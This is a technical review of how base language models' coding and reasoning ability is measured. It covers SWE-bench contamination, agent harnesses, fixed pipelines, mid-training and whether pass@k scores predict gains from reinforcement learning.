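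On three open code models whose training data is known, BenchChecker separated contaminated from clean tasks well, with fewer than 10% false alarms. The researchers then removed the tasks it flagged from public leaderboard results. On medium-difficulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version, the success rates of most of the top ten systems fell by more than 20% of their original values. The average drop was 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025. Newer models may depend less on having seen the fix, but the remaining tasks could also differ in difficulty from those removed.

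These studies produce different figures partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What counts as evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | The model names the file to edit from the issue alone | Up to 76%, compared with up to 53% on outside tasks |
| *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, staged questions | Experts find details not yet shown to the model | Over 65% of tasks |
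| *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, strictest category | The model recalls parts of the fix or its tests | Over 18% of tasks |
| *BenchChecker* | The official fix was probably in the training data | Success rates fall by over 20% of their value without such tasks |

A model may see a fix once among trillions of tokens and retain nothing usable. Remembering a file name doesn't give it the fix, and a model that remembers the fix might have solved the task anyway. The 65% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much contamination raises scores. The drop of 6.0 to 14.4 points after the code was altered is a closer estimate, though it includes the effect of general familiarity.

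Most of this evidence comes from tuned models working as agents, and it may not apply to base models. The Qwen3 results suggest that a base model can reproduce much more memorised text than its tuned version, so recall figures for tuned models could understate how much their base models recall. But a base model that can't follow the format of a SWE-bench harness may be unable to turn a memorised fix into a successful edit. An evaluator would need to run the recall tests on the base model itself, with prompts that let it continue the text of an issue or a file.

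## Measuring base models on SWE-bench

A model can answer a mathematics problem or write a short program in a single response, but it usually works on a SWE-bench issue as an agent. It writes a command, the harness runs it and appends the output to the context, and the model writes the next command, for as many as 200 rounds in some evaluations. Base models have seen few transcripts like this, so a base model may score zero on SWE-bench even if it knows enough about programming to fix many of the bugs.

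### Why a zero is hard to interpret

Many base models can't reliably write the well-formed tool calls that a harness requires. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), a study by researchers at Nvidia and two American universities, gives this as the reason pass@k over complete runs suits base models poorly. Suppose a fix takes 30 tool calls and one malformed call ends the run. Even if all its decisions were right, a model would finish only 4% of its runs if it formatted 90% of its calls correctly, and 74% if it formatted 99% correctly. Real harnesses often return an error message and let the model try again, which reduces the loss. But *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents trained from a generic pretrained model often misuse their tools or repeat the same actions endlessly.

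Length is another obstacle. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), developers usually pretrain on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and add longer ones only in a short final stage. Whole repositories and commit histories often run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The harness affects scores even after training. One fine-tuned Nemotron model that Singhal and colleagues tested resolved 42.1% of SWE-bench Verified issues in the Codex harness and 59.7% in OpenHands. The weights were identical, so the 17.6-point difference came from how well the model worked with each harness. A base model that has never been trained with any harness could lose far more points.

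### One issue from report to patch

One issue in SWE-bench Verified concerns the Symbol class in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A Python class can list its permitted attributes in a variable named `__slots__`. If the class and all its parents define `__slots__`, Python doesn't give each object the general-purpose dictionary, `__dict__`, that it otherwise would. The person who filed the issue reports that symbols had no `__dict__` in SymPy 1.6.2 but have an empty one in version 1.7, and suspects that a parent class accidentally stopped defining `__slots__`, but doesn't know which.

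Yang and colleagues show part of a successful run on this issue. The agent wrote a short script that created a symbol and printed its `__dict__`, which reproduced the bug. It edited the code and reran the script, but the dictionary was still there. It then tried to list Symbol's parent classes with a one-line command, got a syntax error, and put the code in a file instead. The output showed that a class called Printable had no `__slots__`. The agent opened the file that defines Printable and added one line, `__slots__ = ()`. This time the script gave the expected error. The official fix changes the same file, and the agent's patch passed the hidden tests.

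Many base models could probably write that line if someone pointed them to Printable. The hard part was finding the class, which took several rounds of commands and outputs. When a base model fails on an issue like this, an evaluator can't tell whether the model would never have thought to check the parent classes or couldn't issue the commands.

Researchers have three main ways around the problem, and each changes what the score measures.

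| Method | What it adds to the model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed pipeline, such as Agentless | A plan written by people, and the text of the chosen files | Exploring, running code and revising a failed fix |
| Fine-tuning on agent transcripts | The tool format, and working habits from the transcripts | What the unmodified model could do |
| Proxy questions, such as APTBench | Context prepared by the evaluator | Acting over many rounds and recovering from mistakes |

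### A fixed pipeline

Agentless, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces an agent's free choice of actions with a fixed series of prompts. In the Kimi-Dev version, the model first gets the issue and a list of the repository's files, and names up to five files to edit. It then gets the full text of those files and writes blocks that pair existing lines of code with their replacements. A program applies the edits. Because the model never calls a tool, a base model needs to follow only two answer formats, which worked examples could demonstrate.

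The pipeline also lets an evaluator test bug finding and bug fixing separately. The official patch shows which files needed editing, so the evaluator can grade the model's choice of files without running any code. The evaluator can then give the model the correct files and test only the fix.

On the SymPy issue, however, the fully trained Kimi-Dev model never named the right file in 40 runs of the Agentless pipeline. It usually chose the file that defines Symbol. The successful agent was this same model after fine-tuning on agent transcripts. A pass@40 of zero with Agentless may therefore mean only that the model needed to run some code.

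Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also writes tests to choose among its own patches. Across all the tests it generates for an issue, let F be the number that fail before a patch and FP the number of those that pass after it. Let P be the number that pass before the patch and PP the number of those that still pass. The patch's score is

FP/F + PP/P

Kimi-Dev resolved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test. Using 40 tests to choose the highest-scoring of 40 patches raised this to 60.4%. Its pass@30, judged by the official tests, was 73.8%, so on at least 13% of the issues the model wrote a correct patch but submitted a wrong one.

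All these scores come from a heavily trained model, which began as the base model Qwen2.5-72B and went through about 150 billion tokens of mid-training, then supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even when Yang and colleagues compared different amounts of mid-training, they first fine-tuned each version on 2,000 examples of the repair task.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, measured what reinforcement learning on the repair step adds. Their Nvidia model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It had already gone through SFT on 125,000 agent samples and 389,000 Agentless samples, and then several stages of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Most training issues had no environment for running the code, so another language model judged the patches.

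| SWE-bench Verified | Before repair training | After repair training |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless Mini, average of 4 attempts | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| Agentless Mini, pass@4 | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| OpenHands, average of 4 attempts | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| OpenHands, pass@4 | 64.2% | 65.0% |

In Agentless Mini, a separate retrieval model picks five candidate files, so this test mainly measures repair. Pass@4 rose almost as much as average accuracy, which would be unusual if training had only made the model more reliable on issues it already solved often. But the pass@4 gain is 11 issues out of 500, and four attempts are far too few to show whether the starting model would catch up with more attempts. The OpenHands gains are no larger than the roughly one-point variation that Singhal and colleagues saw between repeated runs of another Nvidia model. The comparison also shows nothing about the base model,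 because it began so late in training.

### Fine-tuning on agent transcripts first

The most direct evidence about a true base model comes from another Kimi-Dev experiment. Yang and colleagues took the model at four stages: the original Qwen2.5-72B base model, after mid-training, after SFT, and after the final reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned each on up to 5,016 transcripts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent on synthetic issues, then ran all four as agents on SWE-bench Verified.

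After training on all the transcripts, about 400 million tokens, the base model became a fairly capable agent. In three runs over the test set, or 1,500 attempts, Yang and colleagues report 484 successes if they stopped each attempt when the agent had first finished its fix, and 94 more by the end, for a success rate of about 39%. The final model had 605 and 113, or about 48%. Mid-training, SFT and reinforcement learning together therefore added roughly nine points once both models had learned to work as agents. Without the transcripts, the comparison would have mixed this difference with the base model's difficulty in using the tools.

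It is less clear how much of the 39% reflects ability the base model already had. The transcripts demonstrate both a tool format and a method, which is to reproduce the bug, edit the code, rerun the script and check unusual cases. They contain far more information than the two-token cues that unlocked mathematical reasoning in Olmo. Measuring the model after different numbers of transcripts helps separate these effects, because a model that lacks only the format should improve quickly and then level off. The final Kimi-Dev model needed about 8 million tokens of transcripts, or 100 examples, to match the best single-attempt score that the base model reached with 400 million, so the base model was evidently learning more than the tool format.

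Rankings were erratic after very small amounts of fine-tuning, so an evaluator who tried only one amount could have ranked the models in the wrong order. With no transcripts, the SFT model did better as an agent than the one trained with reinforcement learning, which Yang and colleagues suspect had overfitted to the Agentless format. With 200 transcripts, the SFT model's score dropped sharply.

The fully trained agent reached a pass@10 of 74.0%, and Agentless reached a pass@30 of 73.8%. Yang and colleagues take this as proof that agents have more potential. But the two scores differ by only one issue, and the agent had received the extra fine-tuning. An agent's attempt could also last 100 rounds, while Agentless needs two responses to produce a patch, so ten agent attempts may use more computation than 30 Agentless ones. The result suggests that a fixed pipeline needs more attempts to cover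 as many issues, but it compares two trained systems and gives no estimate for Qwen2.5-72B itself.

### What mid-training changes

Singhal and colleagues used the same approach on a much larger scale to compare base models before and after mid-training. They mid-trained the models on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Issues and the code changes that resolved them make up 41% of the data, whole repositories 20%, text from the original pretraining 20%, and agent transcripts 10%. The rest is long documents, commit histories and system logs. They then gave the original and mid-trained models the same SFT, on either 33 or 100 billion tokens. Even 33 billion tokens is about 80 times the largest amount used in the Kimi-Dev experiment, so these scores measure how well a base model responds to extensive training, and only indirectly what it could do beforehand.

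The table shows results for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, after the longer SFT.

| Test set | Original base model: pass@1 | Original base model: pass@3 | Mid-trained on 500 billion tokens: pass@1 | Mid-trained on 500 billion tokens: pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7% | 72.2% | 64.5% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8% | 72.3% | 62.8% | 77.0% |
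| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 41.5% | 35.5% | 45.4% |

The researchers conclude from the higher pass@3 that mid-training enabled the model to solve more problems, as well as making it more reliable. Three attempts are too few to support that conclusion. Some of the gain may also come from shorter runs. On SWE-bench Pro, 4.1% of the original model's runs failed because they filled the context window, compared with 0.6% after mid-training. That 3.5-point difference is as large as the gain in pass@1, although many of those runs would probably have failed anyway. On SWE-bench Verified, the reduction in these failures could account for at most about one point of the 3.8-point gain.

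The agent transcripts helped most. In an earlier trial with 100 billion tokens of mid-training, the original model scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified after the longer SFT. Mid-training raised this to 60.5% without the transcripts and 63.5% with them. As with Olmo 3, part of the "base" model's ability came from training on the output of models that had already received further training.

Mid-training raised the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on SWE-bench Verified from 72.9% to 74.3%, but its scores on Multilingual and Pro fell slightly. Singhal and colleagues caution that each comparison is a single run, so differences of one or two points may be noise. They tested only Nemotron models and didn't try using the same tokens for longer pretraining or SFT.

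The researchers also continued the smaller model's training with 20 steps of GRPO, from one random seed. On SWE-bench Verified, the original model fell from 61.2% to 60.4% and the mid-trained one from 63.2% to 63.0%, so the mid-trained model kept its lead. The researchers say that 20 steps are too few to measure a gain from reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether RLVR sharpens or extends a model's ability on these tasks.

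### Questions that need no agent

Proxy questions test the model without changing it or running it in the harness. APTBench (Qin et al., 2025) converts agent tasks into questions that base models can answer. On the SymPy issue, for instance, an evaluator could show a base model the list of parent classes and ask which file to open next. A correct answer would show that the model can interpret the evidence, but not that it would have collected it on its own.

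Other proxies test narrower skills. LoCoDiff gives a model the full history of changes to a file and scores whether it can write out the file's final contents. RepoBench tests whether it can complete a line of code that depends on another file. A third kind of proxy measures how well the model predicts what a successful agent did, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ P_t

where P_t is the probability that the model gives to each token of the agent's actions and B is the length of those actions in bytes. A lower number means that the model finds the successful actions less surprising. This needs no sampling and no working tool calls. But the model always continues from the successful agent's earlier steps, so its own mistakes never accumulate.

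Practice can raise a proxy score without a matching rise in general skill. On LoCoDiff, which tests whether a model can follow changes to code, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning reproduced none of the 198 files exactly before mid-training and 26.8% of them after 500 billion tokens. In a separate test, Singhal and colleagues mid-trained the model on only 10 billion tokens, half of them file histories and code changes similar to those in LoCoDiff, and it scored 29.8%. It scored 1.3% after the same amount of training without that data. The original zero therefore reflected a lack of practice at this task, and is weak evidence of how many bugs the model could fix. *Before They Can Solve* makes a broader objection that single-response tasks don't require a model to keep track of a changing repository over many steps.

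### Varying attempts and rounds together

An agent is limited by both the number of attempts it gets and the number of rounds in each. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) define PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds. They estimate it the same way as pass@k, from attempts made under that round limit. With T = 0, the model can't use its tool and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

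The researchers tested it on questions that require searching a set of ten paragraphs. For "comparison" questions, such as which of two people was born first, the model can look up each person separately. For "bridge" questions, one search depends on the result of another. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first find out who directed the film and then search for that person. The researchers started with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained one copy with GRPO and another with SFT on expert transcripts, using the same 200 questions. They drew 64 attempts per test question. In the results below, the models were allowed five rounds of search, except on MATH-500, where they had no search tool.

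| Test (100 problems each) | Starting model | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, k = 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| Bridge, k = 64 | 77% | 81% | 73% |
| Comparison, k = 1 | 18.6% | 27.8% | 39.8% |
| Comparison, k = 64 | 82% | 86% | 85% |
| MATH-500, k = 64 | 84% | 84% | 89% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning clearly extended the model's ability only on bridge questions. The final gain was the same on both kinds of search question, with five newly solved and one lost, but the curves had different shapes. On comparison questions, the trained model's lead shrank from 17 points at k = 4 to 4 at k = 64, as the sharpening view predicts. On bridge questions, the trained model started behind and moved ahead as k grew. The researchers' explanation is that bridge questions reward using the first search result to write the second query, a skill that resampling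 rarely supplies. On the five newly solved bridge questions, the starting model usually found the right first paragraph but then repeated its question or picked out the wrong name.

Five gains and one loss are weak evidence for a new ability. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains 11% of the time. SFT on search transcripts, which included no mathematics, also seemed to let the model solve five more MATH-500 problems without losing any, so similar gains can appear without relevant training. And 64 attempts can't rule out rare successes before training. The researchers' own analysis suggests that training mostly changed how often the model used strategies it already had, which is close to what supporters of sharpening believe.

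The SFT model lost seven bridge questions and gained three, and the average number of different search sequences in its 64 attempts fell from 40 to 15. Fine-tuning a base model on agent transcripts before measuring it on code could likewise remove some of the variety that evaluators hope to find at large k. Allowing more rounds can also lower accuracy. In Zhai and colleagues' data, the starting model's single-attempt accuracy on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five, so an evaluator who tested only the longest limit would have underrated it. They prove that PASS@(k,T) can't fall as T grows, but the proof assumes that extra rounds leave an agent's successful attempts unchanged.

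### What a test on SWE-bench would take

In a comparable experiment, researchers would fine-tune a true base model just enough for it to use the harness. They would keep one copy at that stage, train another with reinforcement learning, and compare the two at several limits on the number of rounds. They would need to repeat this with different amounts of fine-tuning to see how much the transcripts contribute.

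The main difficulty is the number of runs. Comparing two models on 500 issues, with 256 attempts per issue for each model, takes 256,000 runs at a single limit, and separate runs at four limits would take over a million. The agent training for Nemotron-Cascade 2 used 1,024 runs per step, so 256,000 runs equal 250 steps of that training. In the 2024 repeated-sampling experiment on SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek's attempts cost less than a cent each, and at that price 256,000 runs would cost about $1,800. Attempts that last 200 rounds and fill a long context cost much more. At an assumed price of $1 each, the comparison at one limit would cost $256,000, excluding training. The search experiment's entire evaluation took only about eight GPU-hours.

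Researchers could reduce the number of attempts by making 16 on every issue and continuing to 256 only where either model has few or no successes. If 150 issues needed all 256, each model would make 44,000 attempts instead of 128,000. Researchers could also save the agent's code after 25, 50 and 100 rounds of a long run and test each version, much as the Kimi-Dev researchers tested the code at the point where the agent first finished its fix. This would approximate the results of lower round limits without new runs, though an agent told it has only 25 rounds may work differently.

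The comparison would also need issues newer than the base model's training data, to guard against memorised fixes, and a second check of accepted patches, in case the tests are weak. For every failed run, the researchers should record whether the model wrote a malformed call, ran out of context or rounds, submitted nothing, or submitted a patch that failed the tests. Only the last kind of failure is fairly direct evidence about the model's ability to fix the bug.

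## How well base-model scores predict results after training

A developer who has several candidate models, but only enough computing power to put one through RLVR, needs to predict how well each would do after training. A practical test of latent capability estimates is therefore whether models that score higher before training also score higher after it. A score might predict a model's final result or its improvement, and these can differ because a model that starts well may finish well without gaining much.

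### Why pass@k might work as a forecast

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of G responses that all fail, so a forecast has to account for the chance that at least one response in the group succeeds. This chance is the problem's pass@G, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^G if each response succeeds with probability p.

| Success rate of one response | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
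| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |

Models with the same pass@1 can differ in how much they learn from reinforcement learning. Suppose one model solves every problem 1% of the time, while another always solves the same 1% of problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 1%. If training compares answers in groups of 64 per problem, the first model has a correct answer to learn from in 47% of its groups. The second learns nothing, because the answers in each of its groups are all right or all wrong.

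The link to pass@k is exact for MaxRL, a variant of reinforcement learning that *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses in most of its experiments. MaxRL averages the updates from the correct responses in a group and makes no update if there are none. A problem's average weight over many groups is therefore its pass@G, where G is the number of responses in a group.

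Larger groups also use more responses. At a 1% success rate, splitting 64 responses into eight groups of 8 gives an expected 0.62 successful groups, meaning groups with at least one success, while a single group of 64 gives 0.47. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested whether the expected number of successful groups predicts learning. They trained very small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working for good. After two or three failures, it is often better to switch to another tool. Before each reinforcement learning run, they calculated from the base model how many groups should contain a successful switch. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

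The length of the run mattered as much as the base model. When the switch appeared in only one of 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining data, no run learned it on the normal budget. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles, but the result suggests that pass@k at one value of k isn't enough to predict what a longer run will learn.

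### Choosing among fine-tuned versions of a model

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of these forecasts in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using over a million GPU-hours. In the main comparisons, they applied many kinds of SFT to an instruction-tuned model. They then trained each resulting version with GRPO at least four times and recorded its best average accuracy on seven mathematics test sets.

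They compared three predictors: pass@1, pass@64, and the loss on held-out examples from the SFT data. This loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to solutions it hasn't seen, and it rises when SFT repeats the same examples too often. The table gives each predictor's Spearman rank correlation with the final result, where 1 means that the two rankings agree exactly and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

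| Starting model and what varied in SFT | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, amount and repetition | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, amount and repetition | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

Pass@1 before reinforcement learning predicted final results fairly well, but it was misleadingly high for some kinds of SFT. Training on the shortest examples raised pass@1 quickly, but after reinforcement learning those models scored well below models trained on randomly selected examples. Training for eight passes over the same examples instead of two also raised pass@1 before reinforcement learning but led to a lower score afterwards.

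Predicting final scores was harder than ranking the models. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to half of the models and used it to predict the scores of the other half. For the Mistral versions that differed in the amount and repetition of training data, pass@64 explained on average 57% of the variation in final scores and held-out loss explained 79%, with wide margins of error.

The correlations provide little evidence about true base models. The study included one, Qwen3-4B-Base, but left it out of the correlations because its versions all had similar final scores. SFT raised this model's score substantially before reinforcement learning, but in one experiment more SFT led to a lower final score. Taking the best of several runs also hides some of the variation a developer with only one run would face.

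Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a case in which higher pass@1 before reinforcement learning was associated with worse results from it. They gave the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B between 1 and 5.8 passes of SFT on programming problems, then trained each version with GRPO in groups of eight. More SFT raised pass@1 from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the highest pass@10 reached during GRPO fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. The rank correlation between pass@1 before GRPO and peak pass@10 during it was −0.75. Pass@64 differed by only 3.5 points across the versions, so a developer could hardly have used it to predict such a large difference.

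Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to a loss of variety. The most heavily fine-tuned version began with the least random output, and its pass@1 fell to 2% during GRPO. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight samples contain no success. But the size of the effect is uncertain. When they drew 128 samples per problem, the versions with the least and most SFT scored 59.7% and 55.3% on pass@10 after training, a much smaller gap than between the peaks. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with a pass@1 of at least 35%, showed no reversal, and its versions kept the same order on pass@10. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists held-out loss, large-k pass@k and output randomness as indicators for choosing a version to train.

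### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about base models. The team pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints, and ran GRPO on each checkpoint until its scores stopped improving. On the checkpoint saved after only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%.

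Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before GRPO generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. Bansal and colleagues suggest pass@k as a low-compute check on whether reinforcement learning will work. But the study doesn't compare pass@k with other predictors, such as pass@1 or even the number of pretraining tokens. These might have predicted the checkpoints' order equally well, because nearly every measure of a model improves during pretraining.

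For some early checkpoints, the outcome of training also depended on the random seed, so there was no single result to predict. At 4 billion tokens, one seed gave large gains on GSM8K, while another barely changed pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Both runs started from the same model and had almost identical training rewards. The main results use the favourable seed for these checkpoints, so they show what training can achieve more than what a developer should expect from one run. The problem had disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

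GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when it started directly from a base checkpoint. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and GRPO then lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept rising. The researchers suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so GRPO mainly refined them. A high pass@32 before reinforcement learning can therefore mean that the model has little left to gain at k = 32.

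### Final scores are easier to predict than gains

Bansal and colleagues also pretrained a four-billion-parameter model on the same data. It scored higher on MATH than the smaller model both before and after GRPO, but it didn't gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining produced much larger gains. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) similarly reports that, of two base models trained with GRPO, the one that started higher finished higher but gained less. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 42.0 to 49.8 on an average of twelve tests, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.9 to 21.1.

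Gains on individual problems are even harder to predict from a base model's success rate. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 models trained from two starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On competition problems that the starting model solved at least once but in less than 10% of its samples, its success rate had a rank correlation with the average gain of only 0.19 for the distilled model and 0.29 for the base model.

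Randomness in training doesn't fully explain those low figures. Duan split the trained models into two halves, compared the halves' average gains on each problem, and estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9. Different training runs therefore tended to improve on the same problems, for reasons the success rate mostly didn't capture. The correlations are also low partly because the chosen problems had success rates between 0 and 10%, which leaves little range for a correlation to show.

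The results of earlier training predicted gains better than any measure tested on the starting model. The results of one trained model predicted another's gains with an average correlation of 0.52 for the distilled model and 0.34 for the base model, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best starting-model measure. This method works only when someone has already trained the same starting model.

A developer could instead test a new base model with a short training run. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote and counts the steps before fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. Among seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point gained more from ordinary RLVR. The step count predicted gains at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 on AIME 2024, though seven models is a small sample.

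### Component skills and complete solutions

*Primitives and Paths* proposes measuring both how often a model produces a whole solution and whether it can carry out each step. An evaluator breaks a solution into steps, gives the model the correct input for each, and records the success rate q on every step. The model's "primitive coverage" is the lowest q, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail.

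The paper tests the idea on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three small models received different amounts of SFT on the separate operations and on combinations, which produced 18 versions. Each version then went through the same GRPO training on problems with two to four operations.

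Pass@64 predicted well which versions would improve. All nine versions with a pass@64 above zero on the test problems improved, and only one of the nine at zero did. Primitive coverage was a much weaker predictor. In three versions, the model performed both operations almost perfectly but had a pass@64 of zero, and two of those learned nothing from GRPO. Another three versions improved even though they almost always failed when a prompt asked for G on its own. They could use G inside a complete solution, so the test of individual steps had missed this skill.

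The exception to the pass@64 rule was a version of Gemma-3-1B, whose pass@1 rose from zero to 47.6%. The training logs show that before GRPO it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for GRPO to improve the model, but the results on the 150 test problems had given no sign of this ability. Forecasts should therefore use pass@k measured on the problems the model will train on. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't shown that adding primitive coverage makes predictions better than using complete solutions alone.

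### When the best starting model finished last

Song and colleagues found nearly the reverse of the expected ranking. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, then mid-trained it on worked solutions to logic puzzles about which floor of a tower each person lives on. They did the mid-training in six ways, with one, two or four passes through the data at a high or low learning rate. For reinforcement learning, they introduced clues that combined familiar kinds of reference in new ways, such as "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". The table gives scores on puzzles with such clues, and the scores after reinforcement learning are averages of two runs.

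| Mid-training | Pass@1 before | Pass@16 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, high rate | 1.19% | 8.34% | 21.79% |
| Two passes, high rate | 1.86% | 12.77% | 24.54% |
| Four passes, high rate | 2.02% | 12.77% | 15.15% |
| One pass, low rate | 2.09% | 15.97% | 12.24% |
| Two passes, low rate | 2.05% | 13.43% | 12.74% |
| Four passes, low rate | 1.85% | 11.88% | 18.82% |

The model with the highest pass@1 and pass@16 before reinforcement learning had the lowest score after it. The rank correlation with the final score is −0.83 for pass@1 and −0.75 for pass@16. Loss on ordinary text would have misled a developer too, since it was 12.4 for the eventual winner and 4.1 for the model that finished last. (Kang and colleagues measured loss on held-out SFT examples, so this doesn't contradict their result.)

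Six models are too few to establish that high scores predict bad results, and all six started near zero. Pass@16 is also less informative about rare solutions than the pass@64 that Kang and colleagues used. But the final scores differed by a factor of two, so choosing a model by either starting score would have been a serious mistake. Similar starting scores can also lead to different results. In a single run by Singhal and colleagues, software agents with and without mid-training started with about the same pass@8 on 89 command-line tasks, but after 20 training steps the agent without mid-training had lost six of them.

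### Is pass@256 a ceiling?

A strong correlation across models between pass@k before training and pass@1 after it doesn't show that pass@k limits what training can achieve. Suppose three models have a pass@64 of 20%, 40% and 60% before training, and a pass@1 of 30%, 50% and 70% after it. The correlation is perfect, but each model's pass@1 after training is higher than its pass@64 before. Some practical advice does treat pass@k as a limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) calls pass@256 the "approximate ceiling for RL improvement" and treats pass@8 as a bound when groups have eight responses.

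In the experiments on small models, pass@1 after training exceeded the starting model's pass@k. One version of Qwen3-1.7B in *Primitives and Paths* had a pass@64 of 18.0% before GRPO and a pass@1 of 45.2% after it. The winner in the logic-puzzle experiment had a pass@16 of 12.8% before training and a pass@1 of 24.5% after it. Neither comparison used k = 256, and both involved artificial tasks that the starting models rarely solved.

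On ordinary competition mathematics, a base model's pass@256 has usually been far above the pass@1 it reaches after training. In the 450-step experiment by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 held as a ceiling on the held-out problems, but it overestimated the trained model's pass@1 by about 41 points. Lucky guesses can raise pass@256 further without producing sound reasoning for training to reinforce.

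The pass@8 rule accounts for only one visit to each problem, but a training run can include many. At a success rate of 1%, with eight attempts per visit, the chance of at least one success rises from 7.7% on one visit to 80% over 20 visits, even if the model doesn't improve. Pass@8 on the training problems estimates how many will produce a success on the first visit, which helps a developer choose a group size or remove problems the model is very unlikely to solve. It doesn't limit what the model can learn from later visits or other problems.

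Roitman also treats a pass@64 below 1.5 times pass@1 as a warning sign. Any model with a pass@1 above 67% meets that condition, because pass@64 can't exceed 100%. A model at 70% would trigger the warning even if training could still raise its score by 30 points.
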